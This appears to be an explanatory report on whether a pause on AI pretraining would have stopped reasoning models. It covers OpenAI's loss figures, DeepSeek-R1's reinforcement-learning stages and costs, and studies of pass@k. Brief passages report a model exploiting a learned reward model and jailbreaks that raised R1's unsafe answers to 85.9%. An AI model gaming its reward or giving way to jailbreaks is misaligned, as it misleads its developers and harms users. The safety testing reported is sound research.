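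o3 may still have had a different base model from o1. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* treats OpenAI's products as modifications of a few base models whose relations the company keeps secret, and lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as the recent ones. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 two days before o3, and both have a cutoff of June 2024, so the released version of o3 could plausibly have been built on GPT-4.1's base model or a similar one. The evidence available in 2025 suggested that o1 was probably built on GPT-4o and that o3's base was probably not much larger, but it could not show whether o1 and o3 shared a base model.

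### The loss figures of 2026

Better evidence arrived in late 2026. In November, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's base models, measured on the company's own code. In December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared some of those losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The following figures from that comparison appear in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the same values by model.

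| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Anthropic's index | Gain over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | – |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 15.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 22 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 10 |

Converted to perplexity, these losses are about 2.47 for GPT-4o and o1, 2.46 for o3 and 2.40 for GPT-4.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's losses fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that rate, o3's base model was about one month of progress ahead of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4.5 was about fifteen months ahead. Nearly all the difference in capability between GPT-4o and o3 must therefore have come from something the loss does not measure.

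OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Unlike o1 and o3, it improved mainly through larger-scale pretraining, the older method. It was the largest model OpenAI had trained, and OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* emphasises its broader knowledge, more natural conversation and lower rate of false statements. *On GPT-4.5* quotes the launch message, in which the company warned that the model was not a reasoning model and "won't crush benchmarks". On Anthropic's index it gained 10 points over GPT-4o, while o1 had already gained 15.5 without a lower loss. If a gain counts as large when it at least matches the gain from a new generation of pretraining, both o1 and o3 made large gains.

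According to *On GPT-4.5*, OpenAI rated its reasoning models as medium risk for cybersecurity and for the ability to act autonomously, but rated GPT-4.5 as low risk for both. The company also said GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, although o3 was more capable.

Pretraining still mattered. GPT-4.5 had no comparable reasoning training, and a reasoning model built on it might have beaten o3. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and post-training as letting the model use it. Faisal quotes Kaplan's view that a model's loss tends to set a minimum level for its capabilities but not a maximum. GPT-4.5 fits that view, since its lower loss made it better than GPT-4o even without reasoning training.

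Anthropic also improved its models while their loss stayed almost level, though by less than OpenAI did. Faisal reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. The larger increase came with 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with an extended thinking mode.

The index is internal to Anthropic, so outsiders cannot check how it weights different tests, but Epoch AI's public version supports the general picture. Epoch scores the original GPT-4 of March 2023 at 126.2 and the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 at 127.6, a rise of only 1.4 points in thirteen months. It scores o3-mini at 141.4, with an uncertainty range of 138.7 to 146.9, well above GPT-4 Turbo's range of 123.0 to 128.8. OpenAI's small reasoning model was therefore clearly ahead of its best full-sized model from before GPT-4o.

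Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and loosely links this to reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. But that was five months before o1-preview, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else had already started to speed up progress.

### What equal loss proves

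GPT-4o and o1 probably share a base model, since they have the same knowledge cutoff and o1-preview was released only four months after GPT-4o. They also have the same loss to three decimal places, but that alone wouldn't prove it, because loss is an average and different models can have the same average. Suppose that half the test tokens are Python and half are C++. A base model with a loss of 0.80 on the Python and 1.008 on the C++ would average 0.904, and so would one with losses of 0.70 and 1.108, although the second is better at Python and worse at C++. A small model trained on a lot of text can also match the loss of a larger one trained on less.

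Equal loss shows that the base models were about equally strong at prediction, at least on OpenAI's code, but they could still have differed in weights, size, training data or training cost. The difference of 0.002 in loss between o1 and o3 also does not prove that their base models differed. It could reflect some continued pretraining, a separate run of similar strength or imprecise measurement.

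The choice of test text is a possible weakness. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o further on mathematics before making o3, the resulting model might have been a better starting point for reinforcement learning even though its loss on code had hardly changed. Ivanov found that, in models with public weights, it made little difference whether the loss was measured on code, web text or a mixture of other pretraining data. This is some reassurance, but it is unknown whether the finding holds for OpenAI's models.

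Other doubts about OpenAI's figures matter less here. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. That would distort a comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but not comparisons among GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, which all use the newer tokenizer. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text, which is a reason not to read much into a difference of 0.002. The gap of 0.028 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is fourteen times as large.

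Equal loss makes stronger pretraining an unlikely explanation for the gain, but it doesn't show which part of the later training was responsible. Supervised fine-tuning, tool use and longer thinking would all raise the index without changing the base model's loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, which agrees with what OpenAI said at the time.

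A pause on new pretraining that began on 1 June 2024, just after OpenAI released GPT-4o, would almost certainly not have stopped o1, whose base model very probably existed by then. Whether it would have stopped the released o3 is less certain, because some of that model's training text apparently dated from as late as that June. If OpenAI added that text by continuing to pretrain GPT-4o, o3 falls into the borderline case of continued pretraining. If OpenAI trained a new base model from scratch, a ban on all large pretraining runs would have forbidden it, while a limit on loss set at the level of GPT-4.5 would have allowed it. OpenAI could also have responded to a ban by applying the same reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, and the nearly equal losses suggest that the result would have been about as good.

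## January 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and the V3 base model

R1 is the clearest case for the test because DeepSeek named its base model, DeepSeek-V3, and published that model's weights. OpenAI did not name the base models behind o1 and o3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of R1 and an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero. The preprint appeared in January, and *Nature* published a revised version in September, with a supplement on data and costs.

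DeepSeek-V3-Base is the pretrained model. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model, is V3-Base after supervised fine-tuning and some reinforcement learning. R1-Zero and R1 started from V3-Base.

### The base model

V3-Base has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of the weights belong to blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few experts for each token. Epoch AI counts 256 experts to choose from in each such layer, of which eight are active at a time, plus one that processes every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Inactive weights need no arithmetic, so the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token applies only to the active ones:

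$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That is about a sixth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of understating the cost, but Epoch AI found the figures plausible. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for just under two months. In that time, the chips could theoretically have performed about four times as many operations, but real training runs always fall well short of the theoretical maximum. Epoch also notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks, which Epoch attributes to V3's better design.

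The model's training text ends in July 2024, so DeepSeek very probably began the main run around then or later. A ban on all new pretraining from 1 June 2024 would therefore have prevented V3-Base, and R1 with it, but a ban from 1 January 2025 would have come too late to stop either.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning directly on the base model

R1-Zero was an experiment to test whether a base model could learn to reason from reinforcement learning alone. Most developers first fine-tune a model on example answers. Guo and colleagues skipped that stage because they suspected that human-written solutions, which often leave out checking and backtracking, would limit what the model could discover.

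Each training step began with a batch of questions from the roughly 80,000 that DeepSeek had collected for this kind of training, in mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. The training program put each question into a short template that described a conversation in which an assistant thinks through a problem before answering. The template included an instruction to put the reasoning and the answer between separate markers, but no advice on how to reason, such as to check the result or try another method.

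The model then wrote several answers to each question. In a smaller version of the experiment, on a base model with 32 billion weights, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers per step.

DeepSeek used simple automatic checks to reward correct answers, and a second rule to reward answers that put the reasoning between the right markers. It avoided scoring answers with another neural network because a model can learn to exploit that network's scoring mistakes over a long training run. DeepSeek later saw this happen with a reward model for helpfulness, where the reward kept rising while the trained model's scores on programming contests fell.

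The last part of the step changed the weights, using GRPO. If a group has *G* answers with rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The numerator is the answer's reward minus the group's average, and dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard questions on a common scale. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces it more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

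The training program then adjusts the weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

Here ρ<sub>i</sub> is the probability of answer *i* under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Raising ρ<sub>i</sub> for a right answer increases the total only until ρ<sub>i</sub> reaches 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the total stops increasing in that step once the right answer is 20% more likely, which keeps one batch from changing the model too much. The last term penalizes drift from a reference model. DeepSeek regularly replaced the reference with the latest version of the model, so the model could still change a lot over thousands of steps.

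*DeepSeekMath* had introduced GRPO almost a year earlier, in 2024. GRPO needs fewer computing resources than PPO, the older algorithm it is based on, which trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In that paper, it modestly improved a 7-billion-weight model's score on the MATH set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The algorithm alone therefore does not explain the performance of R1-Zero, which also had a far stronger base model and a much longer training run.

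At the start of the run, V3-Base averaged 15.6% on AIME 2024, the mathematics competition that OpenAI also used. By the end, R1-Zero averaged 77.9%. On MATH problems at the hardest of five levels, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though no rule rewarded length. Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in the model's reasoning and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became common only after step 8,000.

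This training could only work if the base model sometimes got the answer right. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the *Nature* paper, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that V3-Base had to be a decent guesser already. DeepSeek's early failures support this. Reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion weights, produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and their longer answers tended to become repetitive. Later experiments examined whether the training gave V3-Base new abilities or only made existing ones more reliable.

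### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but a poor product. It mixed Chinese and English, its reasoning was hard to read, and it followed instructions badly. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 from V3-Base in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of long worked solutions. Most came from R1-Zero: DeepSeek kept correct and readable ones, had the V3 chat model tidy them up, and had people check the results.
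2. It applied reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, and added about 200,000 others on writing, factual questions and similar tasks, partly from V3's own fine-tuning data. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on all 800,000.
4. It applied a last round of reinforcement learning to both reasoning problems and general requests. For the general requests, reward models trained on ranked answers judged helpfulness and harmlessness.

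The *Nature* version gives scores after each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model rates a model's answers to everyday requests above those of a reference model.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
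| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

R1 scored barely higher than R1-Zero on AIME and slightly lower on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. R1's extra training stages mostly improved programming and everyday usefulness.

In the third stage, DeepSeek trained V3-Base to imitate 800,000 examples averaging about 5,400 tokens each. That makes 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the pretraining text, and DeepSeek went through them two or three times. The resulting model scored 78.1% on AIME, although its weights had never gone through reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning had produced a good reasoner, training on its written solutions was enough to pass on nearly all of the mathematical gain.

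DeepSeek also used the same examples to fine-tune six existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. The fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead applied more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to the same base model, it scored only 47.0%. So the release of R1 let anyone improve many existing base models without new pretraining or much reinforcement learning of their own.

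### How large the gain was

The supplement also compares R1 with the chat model built on the same base. The benchmarks include MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects; SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts; and LiveCodeBench, which uses recent programming-contest problems.

| Test | V3-Base | V3 (chat) | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
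| AIME 2025 | – | 22% | – | 75% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | 75.9% | 68.9% | 84.0% |
| SimpleQA | 20.1% | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | – | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |

The January preprint gave R1-Zero a score of 71.0% on AIME 2024, lower than in the later version, and 73.3% on GPQA Diamond. R1's scores on both tests did not change between versions. The difference for R1-Zero may come from longer training. The preprint's charts show about 8,000 training steps, according to Epoch AI, and the later version describes changes in the model's behaviour after that point.

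After reinforcement learning, R1-Zero scored 62 points higher than V3-Base on AIME 2024, or 55 points higher using the preprint's figure. R1 scored 41 points higher than the V3 chat model. V3-Base had never learned to answer questions in a required format, so some of the 62-point gain probably came from learning to finish an answer and mark it properly, and the figure overstates the improvement in reasoning. The 41-point gain probably understates it, because the V3 chat model had already learned from an early reasoning model during post-training.

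The comparison with the chat model is more useful for assessing a pause, because the chat model is the best DeepSeek could have offered without R1. R1's 41-point gain over it is still large. R1's 79.8% was also close to the 79.2% that OpenAI reported for o1, and Epoch found o1 ahead on 6 of the 11 benchmarks for which both had scores.

V3-Base's training text, like o3's, could have included the AIME 2024 problems. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, including about six million documents in mathematics alone, but says reworded copies could remain. On the 2025 exam, R1 solved 75% of the problems and V3 solved 22%, so memorised questions do not explain the improvement.

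Some of the gain came from more computation per answer. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711. Giving GPT-4o sixteen attempts at each problem and taking the most common answer used more tokens than R1 but barely raised its score. The extra tokens helped R1 because it had learned to use them effectively.

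The gains were largest where DeepSeek had applied the most reinforcement learning. R1 was only seven points better than V3 at fixing bugs in real software, and Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because the tests take too long to run. As with o1, the unevenness is further evidence that the gains came from post-training.

Post-training also changed how dangerous the model could be. DeepSeek tested its models on 1,120 questions about subjects such as crime, violence and discrimination, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without an external filter, V3 gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of the questions and R1 to 25.2%. When the testers added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the rates rose to 36.4% for V3 and 85.9% for R1. DeepSeek warned that better reasoning could make harmful plans more workable. A regulator who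 examined only V3-Base would not have seen any of this.

### What the training cost

DeepSeek counts the hours each chip was in use and values them at a rental price of $2 an hour. The V3 figures come from its technical report and the R1 figures from the *Nature* supplement.

| Work | Chip-hours (H800) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
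| V3: post-training of the chat model | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three rows add up to 147,000 chip-hours and $294,000. V3 took 2,788,000 chip-hours, so turning its base into R1 required about 5% more. A company that already had R1-Zero's outputs could have done the rest with 46,000 chip-hours, less than 2% of what V3 took.

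News reports gave several different numbers of chips and hours. Reuters, in a story carried by CTV News, reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 for 80 hours on 512 chips. The supplement also gives 512 chips, written as "64\*8", presumably 64 servers with eight chips each. The figure of 2,048 chips is for the pretraining of V3. Running 512 chips for 80 hours uses only 41,000 chip-hours, or $82,000. The $294,000 in the same story also includes R1-Zero, which ran on the same number of chips for about 198 hours, and the creation of the data.

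The $294,000 for R1's post-training comes on top of the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek spent on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It also leaves out salaries and any failed or preparatory experiments. DeepSeek first tried the method on a model with 30 billion weights, using older A100 chips. It also tried scoring individual steps of reasoning, and a search method like the one behind the Go program AlphaGo, but dropped both. The V3 figure similarly excludes earlier research and trial runs. American officials have also questioned DeepSeek's account of its hardware, and told Reuters that the company had access to large numbers of H100 chips despite export controls. Nvidia disputed this. Even if R1's post-training cost five times the published figure, that would still be only about a quarter of V3's cost.

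Most compute rules count operations rather than chip-hours, however. Before DeepSeek published its costs, Epoch estimated the number of operations in R1-Zero's training. It assumed 8,000 steps, each with 64 answers to each of 1,024 questions, and an average of 4,000 tokens per answer. At eight operations per active weight per token, to cover both writing the answers and learning from them, that comes to about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, nearly a fifth of pretraining. Epoch warned that the number of answers was a guess based on *DeepSeekMath*. The guess was too high, since even at their theoretical maximum speed the chips could have performed only 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours.

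If DeepSeek instead used 512 answers per step, as it did with the 32-billion-weight model, Epoch's formula gives about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or 0.15% of pretraining. R1-Zero's share of chip-hours was much larger, at 3.6% of V3's, probably because a model writes its attempts one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Reinforcement learning could therefore look much smaller under a rule that counts operations than its electricity or rental bill would suggest.

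### Did other models' text explain the result?

When R1 came out, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, R1's gain might have come from imitating a stronger model, and would be weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning can do with an existing base model. Scientific American reports that DeepSeek denied the claim to the *Nature* referees and said R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

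DeepSeek conceded that V3-Base had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such text on purpose. Its researchers also acknowledged that the pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, which helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

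The pretraining data cannot by itself explain the difference between V3-Base and R1-Zero, because both models learned from it. At most, it could explain why V3-Base responded so well to reinforcement learning. The data ended in July 2024, so it could not have included anything written by o1, which OpenAI first released that September.

Guo and colleagues also ran a control experiment, in which they trained Qwen2-Math-7B with about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Alibaba had released this small mathematics model in August 2024, before any reasoning model was public. It then scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. The method therefore works on a base model that cannot have been trained on o1's reasoning, although the gain was much smaller than R1-Zero's and Qwen2-Math could still have been trained on answers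 from older OpenAI models. The result also qualifies DeepSeek's finding that small models do not benefit, because it shows that a model with 7 billion weights can improve if its earlier training has already made it good at mathematics.

Outside researchers mostly accepted DeepSeek's account. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the rebuttal as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who peer-reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek had not needed them.

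Another objection is that the V3 chat model is an imperfect baseline, because it and the R1 series contributed to each other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that V3's post-training used material from a model in the R1 series to improve its reasoning, and R1 then reused part of V3's fine-tuning data. This does not affect R1-Zero, which started from V3-Base, before any of that fine-tuning. Science News reports that DeepSeek had also trained V3-Base "in the traditional supervised manner", which would undermine the comparison, but by DeepSeek's account that training came later and produced the chat model.

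### A year of improvements to the same base

DeepSeek kept building on V3-Base through 2025. In May it released R1-0528, an update of R1 with more post-training. In August it released V3.1, built on a version of V3-Base that had undergone some continued pretraining. In December it released V3.2, whose base model was V3.1's with another round of continued pretraining.

Post-training grew quickly relative to pretraining. It took about 0.2% as many chip-hours as pretraining for the V3 chat model, and about 5% for R1-Zero and R1 together. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that post-training for V3.2 exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost. If that refers to V3's original pretraining, V3.2's post-training took more than 266,000 chip-hours, nearly twice as many as that of R1-Zero and R1 together. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to exclude fine-tuning from their compute counts, partly because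 it usually took about 1%.

The method extended R1's. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models from the same base, in fields including mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists generated training examples for a single general model, which DeepSeek then trained further with GRPO. Much of the new material was for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. For these, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 simulated environments and 85,000 prompts.

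*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the model performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released four months earlier, on several reasoning benchmarks. A variant called V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker penalty for long answers, matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro at reasoning and reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Those problems require written proofs, and DeepSeek had left proof problems out of R1's training. The company still thought the gap between open models and the best closed ones was widening, partly because open developers spent too little on post-training.

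Continued pretraining makes V3.2 a less clear case than R1. The main part of the last round used 944 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations by the usual rule, some 6% of V3's original pretraining. It was meant to teach the model to process long inputs with less computation, by having each token draw on at most 2,048 earlier ones instead of all of them. DeepSeek checked whether this had changed the model's abilities by giving the old and new bases the same post-training. The resulting models, V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp, had similar benchmark scores and nearly equal ratings from human users. The 944 billion tokens therefore seem to have contributed little directly, and the later improvement from V3.2-Exp to V3.2 came from post-training.

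There is no such comparison for the continued pretraining behind V3.1, so its share of the progress since R1 is unknown. A pause from 1 January 2025 that forbade only new base models would have allowed the whole series. If the pause had also forbidden continued pretraining, DeepSeek could still have released R1 and R1-0528 and kept applying reinforcement learning to V3-Base. But it would have lacked the more efficient processing of long inputs, which it considered important for making post-training effective at scale.

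## 2025 to 2026: experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws out what the base has

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise V3-Base's score on AIME 2024 from about 16% to 78%, but the scores do not show whether the training added an ability or drew out a latent one. V3-Base might already have been able to solve most of those problems, but only rarely. From April 2025, researchers tried to distinguish between these two possibilities, mostly using models with up to 32 billion weights, which are much cheaper to study than V3-Base.

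### Success over many attempts

Their main tool was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A base model that is right 5% of the time has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>64</sup>) of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, but a test with one attempt would make it look almost incapable.

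On a real benchmark, *p* differs from problem to problem, so the average cannot simply go into the formula. A model that always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others also averages 5%, but its pass@64 is still 5%. Researchers therefore make *n* attempts at each problem, count the *c* correct ones, and average the following estimate over all the problems:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

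The ratio is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. If one of four attempts is right and *k* is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain no right answer, so the estimate is 0.5.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, but its pass@64 falls from 96% to 60%.

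Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so every correct solution has some chance of appearing. Whether a base model already has an ability therefore depends on how many attempts one counts, and there is no natural limit to that number.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

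Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that reinforcement learning draws out ability the base model already has, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion to versions trained by reinforcement learning. They tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, from school arithmetic to AIME. They also ran similar comparisons on programming and on questions about pictures, but used models that had already been fine-tuned as the starting point.

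The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model's success rate at 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's.

The gap opened during training. Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model with GRPO and tested it at intervals on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

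| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also assigned high probability to solutions the trained model had written, which suggests it could have produced them itself, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

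They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more often and teaches it no new reasoning. But a Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, so a model can learn new reasoning from a stronger model's text.

These runs were short. The longest in the table lasted 450 steps, while R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let a model surpass its base model.

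### Longer training

A team at Nvidia replied in May 2025 with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the ProRL team suspected earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered only one field, such as mathematics. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for longer and reported that it solved some tasks on which the starting model had failed at every number of attempts tested. The team also acknowledged that pass@k had fallen in some cases.

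ProRL started from a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's solutions. It is therefore evidence about adding more reinforcement learning to a reasoning model, and only indirectly about a base model.

Four of ProRL's eight authors then joined Wu and colleagues to test the trained models much harder, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the starting model and the second version of ProRL both solved 2,388. ProRL alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175. Individual tasks varied a good deal:

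- On a hard graph-colouring task, which requires colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match, ProRL raised accuracy on one attempt from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every question.
- On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.
- On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the starting model led by 40% to 30% with 1,024.

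ProRL's claim therefore holds for a small minority of questions. The difference on those questions is large, because a model that fails a question 16,384 times in a row very probably has less than a 0.02% chance of success per attempt. The 175 lost questions matter less than they seem to, since a developer can go back to the old weights.

Most runs do not add even this much, because GRPO provides no training signal on a problem that the model fails at every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that these are the problems that most need new ways of reasoning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), however, describes successful runs on artificial programming problems that the starting models failed at every attempt. The reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. Anyone who stopped such a run early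 would have wrongly concluded that the model could not learn the task.

### Lucky guesses

Wen and colleagues raised a different objection, that pass@k rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1,024 blind guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right answer. A base model can also reach a right answer through faulty reasoning.

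Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek to check each chain of thought several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but under the stricter count the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

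They also explained why rewarding only the answer should improve the reasoning. Suppose a fifth of a model's chains of thought are sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. Under GRPO, sound chains have an average advantage of 1.46 and flawed ones −0.36, so training makes sound chains more common. The effect disappears if flawed chains reach the right answer as often as sound ones.

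However, guessing cannot explain all of the earlier results. Yue and colleagues had checked the base model's correct answers by hand for the hardest school problems it could solve, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems they found one for 5 of 6, leaving out an ambiguous case. Base models also overtook their trained versions in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The stricter count also depends on the judge, a small model that may mark a base model's untidy working more harshly than a mathematician would. The guessing objection weakens the AIME comparisons at very large *k* but leaves the general pattern in place.

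### Experiments that control the pretraining

All these studies used models pretrained on huge collections of text whose contents outsiders do not know. When such a model solves a new kind of problem after reinforcement learning, nobody can be sure whether the method was already in its pretraining data. Other researchers therefore trained small models from scratch on artificial data, so they knew everything the models had learned.

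Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million weights on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths, and counted a solution only if every step was right, to rule out lucky guesses. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% if the model trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which it could solve only occasionally. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not do this.

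This partly reconciles the two positions. Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while researchers who reported new abilities often used puzzles that are rare on the web.

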